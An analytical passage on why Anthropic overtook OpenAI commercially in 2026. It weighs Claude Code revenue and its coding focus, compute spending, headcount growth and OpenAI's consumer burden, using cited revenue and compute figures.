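Anthropic's focus on coding better explains why it passed OpenAI commercially. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts yearly revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5 billion and rising, and its share of the business coding market at 54%. Companies build Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software, so they don't switch as soon as another model scores higher. PitchBook's analysts think that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to 12 months, and that the difficulty of switching lasts longer.

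Coding is also one of the skills AI research needs most, so by specialising in it, Anthropic could use the same models to please customers and strengthen its self-improvement loop. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate for 2026, although Anthropic's lead among developers came before any clear evidence that AI was speeding up research.

Customers still respond to model quality. Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. The slowdown came when OpenAI had the better model, and Mowshowitz attributes it partly to disappointing versions of Opus and the impressive GPT-6 Astra.

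Anthropic also used its revenue to buy compute. Its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026, but revenue grew so fast that it spent more in those six months, about $7.8 billion, than in all of 2025. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which turned the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss, according to Rijo.

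METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute could still have helped Anthropic pass OpenAI. Anthropic could have used extra chips for experiments or for running AI agents. Steady growth in compute could also have brought it closer to OpenAI without accelerating its own progress. But its largest compute deals came too late to matter. Anthropic began renting Colossus 1 only in May 2026, and InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* lists a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts that starts in 2027.

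Staff growth is a weaker explanation. Anthropic's revenue per employee implies that its headcount grew about 2.6-fold in the year to September 2026, which is within the usual two- to threefold range for leading developers. Anthropic may have had unusually good researchers from the start, since its founders came from OpenAI, but that would not explain why progress sped up in late 2025.

OpenAI had a large consumer business to serve. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, considers Claude uncompetitive as a consumer product. Being less competitive there may have helped Anthropic's research, because millions of free chatbot users take up chips without directly paying for them. If OpenAI used half its compute for research at the end of 2025, Anthropic could have matched that amount by using 73% of its own.

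Anthropic's actual share is not public, but its revenue is a clue. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned about $1,700 for each H100-equivalent it had at the end of the year, while OpenAI earned about $2,600, assuming OpenAI's revenue grew steadily. Anthropic may have earned less per chip because it used a larger share of its chips for research, or because it earned less from each chip that served customers.
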